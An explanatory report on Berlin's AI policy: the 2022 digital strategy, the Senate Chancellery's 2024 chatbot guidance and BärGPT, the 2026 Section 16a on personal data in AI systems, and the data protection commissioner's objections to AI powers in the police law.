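# Berlin's AI policy: the Senate's rules for public staff, the digital strategy and data protection oversight

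## Who makes AI policy in Berlin, and what the digital strategy says

Berlin is both a city and one of Germany's 16 federal states, so its government does the work of a city hall and a state government. It issues passports and building permits, runs the police and schools, and carries out much of the federal and EU law that applies in the city. Berlin's AI policy mostly concerns the administration's own use of AI. The main texts are a digital strategy from 2022, guidance for public staff from 2024, and a provision on AI systems that the state parliament added to Berlin's E-Government Act in 2026. Two EU regulations, one on personal data and one on AI, take precedence over these texts.

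### The institutions

The Senate is Berlin's state government. It is a cabinet led by the Governing Mayor, and each senator heads a department, as a minister would elsewhere. The House of Representatives, the state parliament, elects the Governing Mayor, passes state laws and the budget, and questions the Senate. The Senate reports on IT matters to the parliament's committee on digitalisation and data protection.

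Digital policy for the whole administration now sits in the Senate Chancellery, the Governing Mayor's office. In 2022 it was still elsewhere. According to the annex to Land Berlin's *Gemeinsam Digital*, the digital strategy of that year, the state's Chief Digital Officer was then also state secretary for digitalisation and represented the interior department. (A state secretary is the official directly below a senator or the Governing Mayor.)

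Berlin has twelve districts below the Senate. Each has its own district office, mayor and elected assembly, though none is an independent town. Residents deal with the districts more often than with the Senate because the districts run the citizens' offices, youth welfare and much of the building control. An AI rule from the Senate Chancellery therefore has to work in twelve administrations that organise their own daily business. The state's IT provider, the ITDZ, supplies the authorities with networks, computing and software.

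A cyberattack in August 2026 strained this division of labour. Attackers got into the state network, hit two Senate departments and later published more than five terabytes of data. The committee record, Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Wortprotokoll DiDat 19/77* (2026), shows that the response involved an emergency staff in the Senate Chancellery, the state's information security officer, a board member of the ITDZ and the IT staff of the departments concerned. Stefan Ziller, a Green member, complained in the committee that the finance department had treated its IT as the Senate Chancellery's responsibility. The finance senator, Stefan Evers of the centre-right CDU, had already called for central control of IT and digitalisation, as ntv's *Evers* (2026) reported. He was his party's lead candidate in an election a month away, but the complaint about scattered responsibilities is much older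 than the campaign. A reform that the House debated in June 2026 reassigns 2,421 tasks among Berlin's authorities to stop them passing residents back and forth, according to ntv's *Viel Einigkeit im Abgeordnetenhaus bei Verwaltungsreform* (2026).

Meike Kamp has been the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information since November 2022. The Senate cannot give her instructions, and she can order a Berlin authority to stop handling personal data unlawfully.

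### Legal basis and risk class

The GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, makes the handling of personal data unlawful unless whoever handles it can point to a legal basis. Article 6 lists six:

- the person's consent
- a contract with the person
- a legal obligation
- someone's vital interests
- a task in the public interest
- the handler's legitimate interests.

Companies often rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis for processing personal data. Public authorities may not do so when they carry out their tasks, and consent seldom helps them, because someone who needs a benefit or a permit is hardly free to refuse. That mostly leaves processing that is necessary for a public task, which the GDPR allows only if the task has a basis in EU or national law.

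A clerk in a district office might paste an applicant's letter into a chatbot to get a summary. The office has a legal basis for reading the letter, since it has to decide the application, but that basis may not cover running the letter through an AI system, possibly on a company's servers. The legal question is harder if the letter mentions an illness, because Article 9 gives stricter protection to special category data, which includes data on health, religion and ethnic origin. Section 16a, the 2026 provision in the E-Government Act, is Berlin's attempt to give authorities a firm legal basis for such uses.

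Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a purely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions for explicit consent, contracts, and laws that permit such decisions with safeguards.

The AI Act, EU Regulation 2024/1689, works differently. It sorts AI systems by the risk of what people use them for:

- **Prohibited:** a short list of practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring.
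- **High risk:** systems in listed fields, among them policing, schooling, recruitment and access to public benefits. Providers and deployers (the bodies that use a system, such as a public authority) have extensive duties, including human oversight.
- **Transparency duties:** a chatbot's provider, for instance, must make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine.
- **Everything else:** few duties or none.

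One language model can fall into different risk classes under the AI Act, depending on its use. An office that uses it to turn a letter into plain German has few duties. If the same office used it to assess who is entitled to a benefit, it would be running a high-risk system. The GDPR applies alongside the AI Act, so a system in a low risk class still needs the legal basis that the GDPR requires.

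### "Gemeinsam Digital: Berlin"

The Senate adopted its digital strategy, whose title means roughly "Digital together: Berlin", on 20 December 2022. It began as two separate plans. The first was a digital strategy started in 2018, for which the economics department published a green paper in 2020 surveying what Berlin was already doing and what it lacked. The second was a smart city strategy, meant to connect urban development with digital technology. The Senate Chancellery won federal money for it in 2020 as one of 73 model projects across Germany, according to Land Berlin's *The Fusion of Digitalstrategie and Smart City Strategie*. During the drafting, the Senate merged the two plans and added the strategic parts of the interior department's work on digital administration.

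The drafting took almost two years. In the first phase, from February to August 2021, more than 1,600 people answered online surveys and over 250 came to 21 workshops. The organisers also held 35 interviews as part of an effort to reach what the annex calls "silent groups", such as homeless people, refugees and children. For the second phase, they wrote to 3,000 Berliners and picked 75 of those who replied to form a panel that would roughly mirror the city. The panel discussed goals and then measures, alongside a forum open to any interested public employee. A political board of four state secretaries and four district politicians, meeting under the Chief Digital Officer, accompanied the work, as did an expert council with members from business, research, administration and organised civil society.

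The website for Land Berlin's *Gemeinsam Digital* sets out broad aims for a more sustainable and resilient Berlin that is more oriented to the common good and has a more citizen-friendly administration. A "values compass" in the strategy condenses four guiding ideas from the first round of participation, and the citizens' panel supplied nine success factors for judging results. The finding with the most direct consequences for the administration, from the older digital strategy, was that digitalisation was already happening across Berlin's departments and districts but needed central coordination and better shared infrastructure.

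For the choice of measures the drafters started from more than 600 suggestions, condensed them and compared them with the priorities of the board, the council and the core team. They picked for the first round those measures that already had a responsible body and money. That is a sensible way to get started, though it favours what was ready over what was most needed. For later measures the annex lays down a preparatory procedure, which four outside contractors had developed and tested for the economics department. It has five formats:

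- In a steering round, senior staff and specialists from the Senate departments agree on the problem, the goal and a mandate to work together.
- In an expert dialogue, outside specialists and affected groups help with particular questions.
- In a measures workshop, all the relevant Berlin players write a description of the project.
- Through public participation, mostly online, residents comment on drafts and add ideas.
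- In a decision round, the state secretaries concerned approve the project and release money and staff, if necessary with a formal Senate decision.

A project team then turns the description into a detailed plan. The steps can repeat, and a project can use only the formats it needs. Land Berlin admits in the annex that small groups write project plans under time pressure and that the people affected get involved too late to change anything. The procedure is meant to address this. A weakness is that the final decision round consists of state secretaries, so the districts have no seat in it, even though they will have to run many of the results.

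CityLAB Berlin is a public innovation lab where staff build and test prototypes for the administration. Its best-known AI product is BärGPT, an assistant for public staff that it developed with the Senate Chancellery.

The digital strategy contains little about AI. The annex's chapters on how the strategy came about and how authorities should prepare measures do not mention AI or automated decisions, and neither does the strategy's public overview. This is largely because drafting was nearly finished when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the Senate adopted the text three weeks later. Under the preparatory procedure, a department that wants an AI system goes through the same five formats as one that wants an online form. Nothing in them prompts the department to ask about error rates, training data or human review. The Senate Chancellery and the House of Representatives have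 since dealt with those matters in circulars and in the E-Government Act.

It is harder to establish how much of the strategy has been carried out than to establish that it was adopted, partly because a different body is responsible for each measure. The federal programme paid for writing the strategy until December 2022 and then for five pilot projects, with funding until December 2026. The record on central coordination, which the strategy treated as basic, is poor. Evers's demand in August 2026 essentially repeated what the strategy's drafters had found four years earlier.

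Two timelines in the strategy's annex give different end dates for implementation, December 2025 and December 2026. The later date matches the end of federal funding. As of early December 2026, the strategy is therefore in its last month at best, and the next government will have to decide whether to extend it, replace it or let it lapse.

### The argument over generative AI

Since 2022 the debate has moved from digitalisation in general to generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content from patterns in their training data. Some critics doubt that it suits public administration at all. The House of Representatives held an expert hearing on AI with Jürgen Geuter, a writer known for his criticism of the AI industry, and Benjamin Seibel, who heads CityLAB Berlin and builds AI tools.

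Wikimedia Deutschland, the association that supports the German-language Wikipedia, published a paper in 2025 that compares generative AI with rule-based systems. For a resident's parking permit, for example, a rule-based program checks fixed conditions, such as whether the applicant lives in the zone, whether the car is registered to that person and whether the fee has arrived. The same facts always give the same result, and if the application is refused, the clerk can name the condition that failed. A language model given the same application produces a likely answer. It may be right nearly every time, but its wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones, and its explanation may not match how it reached the answer.

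This is a legal problem for an authority as well as a technical one. German authorities must normally give reasons for a written decision, and a court can review them. Federal administrative procedure law allows a fully automated decision only where a legal provision permits it and the case leaves the authority no discretion. In those cases someone can write the rules in advance, and a rule-based program does the job more cheaply and reliably.

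But much office work does not consist of yes-or-no decisions. Fixed rules cannot summarise a forty-page expert opinion or rewrite a refusal so that the recipient understands it. An official who uses an assistant for a draft, then checks and signs it, has still made the decision. However, checking takes time that overworked offices do not have. The objection to generative AI is therefore strong where the output determines what somebody is entitled to, and much weaker for drafts and summaries, provided that someone actually reads them.

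A second objection concerns priorities. Berlin's chamber of commerce, whose position papers were among the sources for the strategy's measures, complained in 2024 that basic digitisation was failing. Menhard (2026), in *Digitalministerium will KI-Agenten für die Verwaltung*, made a related criticism of the federal digital ministry's enthusiasm for AI agents, systems that carry out several steps of a task on their own. She argues that digitalisation has been so slow partly because authorities keep their knowledge in documents instead of machine-readable data, and that the ministry is promoting agents instead of fixing this. She adds that agents are opaque and make too many mistakes.

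Models improve quickly, so the complaint about mistakes needs retesting with each generation, but the complaint about documents does not depend on the model. A language model can extract names and dates from a scanned form, which may well help with old files, but this does not give the applicant a working online service. If the authority keeps storing the result as another document, the next office has to extract everything again.

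### After the election of September 2026

Berlin elected a new House of Representatives on 20 September 2026. The industry association Bitkom (2026) said the same day that the results in Berlin and the state of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern had again changed the political landscape. Before the election, a coalition of the CDU and the centre-left SPD had governed Berlin under Kai Wegner of the CDU. Wegner had given up his party's lead candidacy in July but planned to stay on as Governing Mayor for the time being, according to dpa's *Wegner* (2026).

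The Left, the Greens and the SPD, which made up the Senate that adopted "Gemeinsam Digital: Berlin" in 2022, want to form the next government. They presented the result of exploratory talks on 17 October and began formal negotiations on 2 November, taz's *Koalitionsbildung in Berlin* (2026) reported. They were still negotiating on 4 December. The SPD's state co-leader, Bettina König, expects a coalition agreement early in 2027 and party decisions in the second half of January, according to dpa's *Koalitionsvertrag soll bis Anfang 2027 stehen*. Elif Eralp of the Left hopes to become Governing Mayor. The outgoing Senate remains as caretaker until the new one takes office.

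The digital post changed hands repeatedly even before the election. Martina Klement was Chief Digital Officer in November 2025. Her successor as state secretary for digitalisation, Matthias Hundt (CDU), was in charge only from early March to mid-May 2026 and formally lost his office on 2 June, according to rbb's *Ex-Digitalstaatssekretär*. He signed a statement on AI in April, during those roughly ten weeks. By 24 August Florian Hauer had the job. ntv's *Staatssekretär räumt nach Hackerangriff offene Fragen ein* (2026) describes him as digitalisation state secretary, and the committee record of 7 September lists him as State Secretary in the Senate Chancellery. If the Chief Digital Officer title still goes with the digital portfolio, as it did in 2022, Hauer now holds it, though probably not for long.

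There is no coalition agreement yet, so there is no coalition policy on AI. The exploratory paper by Linke, Grüne and SPD, *Mehr gemeinsam, mehr Berlin* (2026), has seven chapters on housing, climate and mobility, the economy, families, a Berlin that "functions safely", social cohesion and finance, but none on digital policy. In the housing chapter, the parties promise more digitalisation and standardisation to speed up building.

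Tight finances will limit whatever the three parties agree on. In early December, amid warnings of a budget emergency, all three were lowering expectations, and the Greens' negotiator Werner Graf said that funding for large projects was not yet secure (Rada, 2026, *Koalitionsverhandlungen in Berlin*). The existing AI rules remain in force when the Senate changes. Section 16a applies until the House of Representatives amends it, but a new Senate Chancellery could rewrite the circulars for public staff without a vote in parliament.

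## What public staff may do with AI: the 2024 guidance, BärGPT and the 2026 law

Public staff in Berlin were using AI before the Senate Chancellery issued any circular about it. In August 2023 a member of the House of Representatives asked which AI systems the administration used. The Senate's answer, *KI-Systeme im Einsatz* (2023), counted ordinary automation as AI. Its list includes a chatbot for residents called Bobbi, several police tools, and a device that identifies mosquitoes and ticks. The tax offices had software that sorted returns into risk classes and issued some assessments without human review. The culture department was already using ChatGPT regularly. The Senate admitted that it had no complete overview of the systems its departments were planning.

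### The 2024 guidance

The Senate Chancellery (Senatskanzlei) sent its first rules to the Senate departments, the districts and the special authorities on 16 September 2024, in Circular 02/2024, Senatskanzlei Berlin's *Umgang mit generativen KI-Anwendungen in der Berliner Verwaltung* (2024). The Chancellery attached a guide to writing prompts and ten points of guidance on chatbots, which it had drafted with the ITDZ and the Commissioner.

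The guidance, Senatskanzlei Berlin's *Orientierungshilfe zum Umgang mit LLM-basierten Chatbots im Land Berlin*, is meant for managers and staff who use commercial chatbots on their own responsibility. Its main rules are these:

- Staff may not enter personal data or business secrets, and the chatbot's answers may not contain personal data either.
- The office provides the accounts, normally under a functional address instead of an employee's name. Staff may not open accounts of their own for work, or use the office's accounts privately.
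- Users must switch off the provider's use of their inputs for training, even if this takes a paid licence. They should also switch off the logging of past prompts.
- Every answer is a draft. Someone has to check it for mistakes, invented facts and discrimination.
- A chatbot should not take final decisions, particularly on personnel matters or formal notices to residents. Time pressure and short staffing do not excuse skipping the human check.
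- Staff must label their use of AI and record it in internal notes, and where appropriate in the case file.

Offices must also involve their data protection officer, information security officer and staff council before they start.

The ban on personal data also covers prompts that identify someone without naming them. The guidance forbids, for example, asking for an appraisal of a case worker in a particular unit of a particular authority. Colleagues could work out who is meant. Staff may ask which public data sources might help an urban development project.

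In a footnote, Senatskanzlei Berlin explains why the ban is so broad. Handling personal data with a chatbot will usually be unlawful because it has no legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. Consent rarely provides one, because residents are seldom free to refuse an authority and because consent must be informed. Chatbot providers regularly reserve the right to use personal data for unspecified purposes of their own, so nobody can tell residents what they are agreeing to. If an office has a legal basis in a particular case, it still needs a contract that binds the provider to process the data only on the office's behalf.

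The document mixes prohibitions and recommendations, and the Chancellery presents it as initial guidance. Offices have to write their own service instructions, but the GDPR applies to them whether or not they do.

Senat von Berlin's *Einsatz der Künstlichen Intelligenz in den Berliner Senatsverwaltungen* (2025) shows that departments responded quite differently. By February 2025 the culture department allowed online AI tools on the terms of the circular, while the justice department was still drafting a guide and an instruction. The department for labour and social affairs said that without a central service or hosting, it could not even test tools that complied with data protection law.

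### BärGPT

The Senate Chancellery had been looking for such a central service. In early 2025 it was testing an assistant from the German company Aleph Alpha free of charge, while the finance department was testing two chatbots of its own with all its employees.

Berlin eventually built its own assistant, for reasons the Senate gave in *Einsatz generativer KI-Assistenten in der Berliner Verwaltung und in den Bezirksämtern* (September 2025). CityLAB Berlin had tested several existing assistants with staff from different authorities, and neither their functions nor their output quality met the administration's needs. The Senate also expected its own product to be more economical and easier to steer. It published no test scores or cost comparison with this answer, so outsiders cannot use it to check either claim.

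The Senate Chancellery opened BärGPT on 25 November 2025. According to CityLAB Berlin's *BärGPT* (2025), staff can use the tool to ask questions, to write, translate and summarise texts, and to search their own uploaded files. The Technologiestiftung Berlin, the foundation that runs CityLAB, maintains and develops BärGPT. All employees of the Berlin administration, including those in the districts, can register with their work e-mail address.

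For questions about Berlin's administration, BärGPT uses a method called retrieval-augmented generation:

1. CityLAB's staff assemble a collection of official documents, such as laws, regulations and guides.
2. When someone asks a question, the software searches this collection for relevant passages.
3. It passes those passages to a language model together with the question.
4. The model writes an answer, and the user can click on the references to open the source.

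This makes an answer easier to check but does not guarantee that it is right. The search may miss the relevant passage, the collection may be out of date, or the model may misinterpret the retrieved text. In the free chat, users can also work without documents, so there may be no source to open.

According to a CityLAB Berlin fact sheet, BärGPT runs only on servers in the EU, and inputs are not used for training. The program code is public. The fact sheet describes the language model only as powerful, without naming it, and neither it nor the launch announcement gives figures for users or costs. The Senate's answer of February 2025 gives only a combined planned sum of €2.5 million for that year, covering AI measures, the Chancellery's AI task force and the automation of routine office processes.

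CityLAB also states that BärGPT meets all the requirements of the GDPR, whereas commercial platforms often process data outside the EU and therefore do not comply. But processing data outside the EU does not by itself breach the GDPR, which permits transfers to other countries if certain safeguards are in place. The Commissioner was more cautious about BärGPT than CityLAB was. The 2025 annual report of the Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit describes the assistant as a live trial that began without permission to process personal data. She planned to check, once the new law was in place, whether staff could enter such data.

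The Commissioner's first concern is that nobody can fully trace which personal data went into training the large language models on the market, so a developer has to consider that a model may have been trained unlawfully. The European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, holds that an authority or company may still be able to use such a model lawfully if the system around it protects people well enough. She therefore advises developers to build an assistant that does not depend on one model and to plan the protective measures from the start.

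### Section 16a, paragraph by paragraph

The Senate proposed Section 16a in December 2025, in a bill that also abolished the authorities' duty to keep an address with De-Mail, a little-used secure e-mail service. The law is dated 23 February 2026. The state's law gazette, Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt für Berlin (2026), published it on 6 March, and it came into force the next day.

Paragraph 1 requires authorities to notify the state's central IT management when they introduce an AI system. Security authorities are exempt to the extent that they have a legitimate interest in secrecy. The paragraph sets no deadline or penalty. It is also doubtful whether it covers the many systems already running in March 2026, because it refers to introducing a system.

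Under paragraph 2, an authority may process personal data in an AI system for its public administrative work if it is already entitled to process personal data for that task. The same applies to special category data.

Paragraph 3 sets the conditions, and an authority must meet all of them:

- Entering the personal data must be necessary in order to use the AI system for the authority's work.
- The data must not alter the AI model. This rules out training a model on residents' files. It does not rule out searching uploaded documents, because that leaves the model as it was.
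- The authority must take measures to reduce risk, and the system may output only personal data connected with the task in hand.

The risk-reducing measures must serve seven goals familiar from German data protection practice: data minimisation, availability, integrity, confidentiality, transparency, unlinkability and intervenability. Unlinkability means nobody can combine data collected for different purposes. Intervenability means the authority can correct or delete data and stop the processing, so that people can exercise their rights.

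Under paragraph 4, the authority must explain to its staff beforehand what the system is for, how the technology works and what happens to the data. It must also tell them to check the output for themselves.

The Court of Audit and the Commissioner may use AI systems on the same terms, except that the notification duty does not apply to them because they are independent.

### Is so general a clause enough?

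Section 16a covers both translating a letter about a parking permit and analysing thousands of welfare files, because it names no specific task, type of system or kind of data. In September 2025, the Senate said it planned no state-level exclusions beyond the AI Act's prohibitions and strict rules for high-risk systems.

In the explanatory notes to its bill, *Gesetz zur Änderung des E-Government-Gesetzes Berlin, des Rechnungshofgesetzes und des Berliner Datenschutzgesetzes* (Senat von Berlin, 2025), the Senate argues that existing law had no specific rules for personal data in AI systems, and that neither legitimate interests nor consent could fill the gap. It says that without a new provision, legal uncertainty would hold back the use of AI. It adds that Section 16a creates no new powers to process data, since it builds on those an authority already has.

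If an office's existing power to handle a letter also covers handling it with AI, Section 16a mostly removes doubt, and its general wording does little harm. But the Senate also writes that paragraph 2 creates the legal basis for processing personal data in AI systems. If so, the paragraph permits something that was not permitted before and must itself satisfy the GDPR, which requires such a law to be proportionate. German constitutional law also requires more precise rules the more deeply the state intrudes on people's rights.

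Section 16a is weakest on special category data. For a general law like this, the most obvious exception in Article 9 requires a substantial public interest and "suitable and specific measures" to protect the people concerned. Section 16a applies the same conditions to a diagnosis as to a postal address, and the Senate gives no separate reason in its notes for including sensitive data. An authority can argue that it needs a basis under Article 9 for the underlying task anyway. That argument works where another law already lets the authority use health data, for instance to decide on disability status, but it is weaker where health data turn up by accident.

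The necessity test also has a gap, because it covers whether the AI system needs the data but not whether the office needs the AI system. An office using AI for a pointless purpose could pass it easily. Any barrier to such a use would have to come from the GDPR's own requirement that processing be necessary for the public task.

The Commissioner (Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit) supported a separate provision and helped to shape it. She explains that private companies relying on legitimate interests as their legal basis must weigh them against the interests of the people affected, which forces them to take protective measures. Authorities cannot use that legal basis, so she wanted equivalent measures in the statute. The rule that data must not alter the model and the list of seven goals were both important to her.

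The Senate Chancellery adopted her main proposals but left out others. She particularly regretted the omission of an evaluation clause, which could have required a fresh assessment of the risks as the technology changes. The Senate put a duty of regular review in the explanatory notes, which carry much less weight than the text of the law. Her support for the provision counts for a good deal, although she advised on it and so is not an outside reviewer, and a court could still disagree with her.

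Section 16a is probably a sufficient legal basis when an official uses AI on a document the office already holds and may read in full. It looks like a weak basis for systems that compare or rank people across many files. The Senate described the amendment as a step before a broader Digital Act. If the next government still wants that act, the House of Representatives could use it to add an evaluation clause and separate rules for sensitive data.

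### An illustration: the complaint letter

In an invented case, a resident writes six pages to her district office about the ventilation system of a restaurant below her flat. The noise keeps her awake, and she mentions that lack of sleep brings on her epileptic seizures. An official wants a half-page summary of the letter.

Under the 2024 guidance, he may not paste the letter into a commercial chatbot. Deleting her name would not be enough, because the restaurant's address and the position of the flat may identify her. Asking for her consent would not help either. He could ask the chatbot how authorities usually measure noise at night, but he would have to summarise the letter himself. In its first months, BärGPT could not be used with personal data either.

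Since 7 March 2026 he has had to check the conditions of Section 16a instead. The office investigates noise complaints, so it may process the letter. It also needs a basis for using the information about epilepsy, and it may well have one if the illness affects how urgent the case is. He has to enter the text to get a summary, but he should leave out two pages about the resident's quarrel with the landlord if they are irrelevant to the noise complaint. The system must not learn from the letter. The office must control who can see the upload and when the system deletes it, and the summary must not include anything she once wrote to the youth welfare office.

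Then he has to check the summary. If it turns "seizures" into "sleep problems", only someone who has read the letter will notice. Checking six pages may take most of the time he saved. Saving time is more plausible with a file of several hundred pages, but he is also less likely to check a file that long thoroughly.

Section 16a does not limit public staff to BärGPT. A commercial assistant could also qualify if the contract and technical settings meet the conditions, but a free chatbot whose provider trains its models on the inputs would not.

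### Which rules apply now

On 12 May 2026, two months after the law took effect, the Senate Chancellery (Senatskanzlei Berlin) told the authorities about it in circular 1/2026, *Information über das Inkrafttreten des neuen § 16a E-Government-Gesetz Berlin* (2026). In the circular, the Chancellery describes BärGPT as considerably more useful now that staff can enter personal data. It thanks the Commissioner for her cooperation but does not give the result of the check she had announced.

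The circular also does not mention the 2024 guidance, and it is unclear whether the Chancellery has revised that guidance since. Its warnings about public chatbots remain sound, but its statement that a legal basis is usually missing no longer holds for AI systems that meet the conditions of Section 16a. An official who finds only the 2024 guidance could easily conclude that the law still forbids these systems. In September 2025 the Senate had also promised a paper of key points on generative AI and a framework agreement with the main staff council to protect employees, but the circular mentions neither.

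The register of AI systems is similarly uncertain. The federal government runs a platform called MaKI ("marketplace of AI possibilities"), where authorities can list the systems they use. The Senate was considering it in September 2025, and by May 2026 the Chancellery intended to use it as Berlin's central transparency register. It is not clear whether Berlin's entries have begun to appear there. The law does not require the Chancellery to publish anything, because paragraph 1 only requires authorities to notify the Chancellery. Until a register works, residents depend on members of parliament to ask for lists of systems, as members did in 2023 and 2025.

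Districts add rules of their own. The district office of Marzahn-Hellersdorf, in the east of the city, adopted an AI directive in October 2025, citing circular 02/2024 as a basis. Staff wrote the directive with the help of AI, according to its cover (Bezirksamt Marzahn-Hellersdorf, 2025). Under its basic rule, staff may enter only material that is freely available on the internet. This is stricter than the Senate Chancellery's guidance, which does not ban every internal document. The district is more lenient about accounts. Employees may sign up to services such as ChatGPT with their own work e-mail address, although the Chancellery wanted to keep their names out of such accounts.

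The directive is not entirely consistent. One of its model prompts asks for a summary of an "attached document", and another for the main points of a new building project, so employees could easily think they may upload internal papers. More importantly, the district adopted the directive before Section 16a existed. Under the directive as it stood in October 2025, the official with the complaint letter could not use AI on that letter in Marzahn-Hellersdorf, even if the new law permits it. Section 16a allows authorities to use AI but does not oblige them to, so a district may keep the stricter rule. The district office can also update the directive for new legislation without another formal decision.

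### The stolen files

The cyberattack of August 2026 soon created a much larger use for AI than summarising letters. The hacker group Rhysida tried to extort money from the Senate, failed, and put 1.4 million files on the dark web, according to DW's *Cyberattack in Berlin* (2026). In the parliamentary committee on 7 September, members asked how many people the theft affected and how many of them had been warned. State Secretary Florian Hauer replied that he could give only an interim report, as the record of the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin shows. He treated assessing the damage as separate from securing the network, where experts had seen no further activity by the attackers since mid-August.

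n-tv's *KI soll Risiko von gehackten Berliner Daten bewerten helfen* (2026) reported the same day that AI was to help identify which of the published files were especially sensitive. At one minute per file, 1.4 million files would take one person more than 23,000 hours to check, or around 14 years of full-time work.

Section 16a is the most likely legal basis for this, although the Senate may be relying on another. The GDPR requires an authority to inform people if a data breach is likely to put them at high risk, so the authority has to know whose data the files contain. It may process the data for that task. The files must not be used to train the model, and the results may be used only to assess the damage. If an outside firm runs the analysis, it needs a contract that binds it to the authority's instructions, since Section 16a permits only authorities to process the data.

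The system's more serious mistake would be to miss a sensitive file, such as a medical report, because the person concerned may then never receive a warning. Marking a harmless file as sensitive only wastes some staff time. Staff would therefore need to check samples of the files ranked as harmless, as well as those at the top of the list.

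## Where the data protection commissioner has objected: police, schools and commercial AI

The Commissioner worked with the Senate Chancellery on the 2024 guidance and on Section 16a, and got much of what she wanted. She had less success with the police law that the House of Representatives passed in December 2025. It gives the police several new powers to use AI, and she considers parts of it unconstitutional. Also in 2025, she reprimanded the education department over an AI assistant for teachers and asked Apple and Google to block a Chinese chatbot.

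### What the Commissioner can do

The Commissioner advises the parliament and the authorities, investigates complaints, and audits both authorities and companies. Under the GDPR she can also take formal measures:

- a warning, if an organisation's plans would probably break the law
- a reprimand, if it has already broken the law
- an order to change or stop the processing
- a fine.

In 2025 the commissioner issued 53 reprimands, one warning and 59 fines, but no orders, according to the annual report of her office, the Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit. The fines totalled €79,450, an average of about €1,350.

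The Commissioner's position is weaker when a public authority breaks the rules. The GDPR lets each member state decide whether its public bodies can be fined, and German law generally rules this out. Individual officials can be fined, for instance for searching the police database without authorisation. Much police work falls under a separate EU directive instead of the GDPR. The Commissioner can say that she thinks a law is unconstitutional, but only a court can strike it down.

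### The new police law

The General Security and Order Act (ASOG) sets out what Berlin's police may do to prevent crime and avert danger. In July 2025 the governing CDU and SPD introduced a reform bill of more than 700 pages. They proposed substantial amendments in November, and the Commissioner complained that she had too little time to examine them fully. The House passed the law on 4 December with the votes of the CDU, the SPD and the far-right AfD, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Berlin state government to expand surveillance powers* (2025), a partisan source that opposes the reform.

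#### Behaviour analysis (section 24e)

Under section 24e, the police may film "crime-ridden places" and use software to search the footage for behaviour that suggests a crime or an accident, such as a fight or someone lying on the ground. The interior department decides by regulation which places qualify. The Commissioner wanted parliament to decide this, because the cameras record nearly everyone who passes, and hardly any of those people have given the police a reason to film them.

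The coalition described the software as an assistant for officers who watch the screens. In her statement on the first draft, *Stellungnahme der Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit zum Gesetzentwurf* (2025), the Commissioner pointed out that the bill also covered stored recordings. The police may keep these for up to a month, and in some cases longer, whereas the usual limit had been 48 hours. Software could therefore analyse people's movements and social contacts later. Other sections extend behaviour analysis to endangered buildings, public events and the overview footage that police use to direct operations. She concluded that behaviour analysis would apply to almost every kind of police video surveillance.

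The November amendments met some of these concerns. Officers must look at the footage or the scene before they act against anyone, and the software may not trigger a police measure by itself. The law also forbids biometric remote identification, such as recognising passers-by from their faces, and using the footage to train or test programs that do this. The House amended the police law again on 9 March 2026 (Senatsverwaltung für Justiz und Verbraucherschutz, *Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt für Berlin*, 2026), but an SPD member still quoted these limits from the law in June.

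#### Matching faces and voices with the internet (section 28a)

The ban on biometric identification applies to the cameras, but Section 28a lets the police compare a person's face or voice with publicly accessible material on the internet to find out who or where that person is. They may do this only if averting the danger or preventing the crime would otherwise be hopeless or much harder.

In November the coalition extended the power to the "contacts and companions" of people the police consider dangerous. Under the law, these contacts must be more than fleeting acquaintances, but they need not be suspects themselves. In her second statement, *Stellungnahme der Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit zum Änderungsantrag*, the Commissioner asked the coalition to delete the extension, but it remained in the law.

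The Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin research institute funded jointly by the federal government and the state, published its assessment of the adopted law in March 2026. *Stellungnahme zur Novellierung des Allgemeinen Sicherheits- und Ordnungsgesetzes Berlin (ASOG Bln)* (Botta, Kammerer and colleagues, 2026) recommends deleting section 28a. The AI Act prohibits AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. The institute doubts that the police could make the comparison without such a database. If that is right, section 28a is largely unusable for faces, because Berlin law cannot override an EU prohibition.

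#### Training AI on police data (section 42d)

Section 16a forbids ordinary authorities from letting residents' data alter an AI model, but Section 42d of the police law allows the police and the fire service to reuse personal data they already hold to train and test AI systems. The section does not exclude data about victims, witnesses and bystanders, who appear in police files alongside suspects.

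The Commissioner still considers section 42d unconstitutional despite the November amendments. Her main argument relies on a test from the Federal Constitutional Court. Roughly, the police may use data for a new purpose only if they could lawfully collect the same data again for that purpose by equally intrusive means. She says section 42d does not take enough account of this test or define the AI systems' purpose precisely enough. In practice, it is also hard to remove someone's data from a model trained on it.

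The safeguards in the final text forbid the police to re-identify people in anonymised data, limit storage to two years and require measures against discriminatory algorithms. But the authorities may skip anonymisation, and even replacing names with codes, if the effort would be disproportionate. Botta and colleagues expect the authorities to use this exception routinely, because complex data such as video are very hard to anonymise.

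#### Automated data analysis (section 47a)

Section 47a lets the police combine their separate databases on one platform and analyse them automatically. The material can include case files, telecommunications data and data from registers and the internet. The process has two stages:

1. The police merge and link the data. The law sets no threshold for this, such as a concrete danger.
2. They analyse the merged data. For this they need a sufficiently serious danger, for example to someone's life, or specific signs of a serious or terrorist offence. Each search must start from terms that come out of an actual case.

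The Commissioner says that even the first stage needs a threshold, because merging data changes the purpose for which the police hold them. According to her, the Hesse and Hamburg laws that the coalition said it had used as models contain such thresholds.

Her other main objection concerns self-learning systems, which develop patterns from data instead of following steps set by people. The first draft excluded them. According to its explanatory notes, the Federal Constitutional Court had said in a 2023 judgment that such systems were subject to extremely restrictive conditions, and these conditions were not yet clear enough to write into law. In November the coalition allowed the systems anyway, because it wanted a wider choice of suppliers and more regard for Europe's digital sovereignty.

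These may be good reasons for a purchase, but they do not resolve the constitutional question. The amendment does not explain how the court's conditions had become clearer since July.

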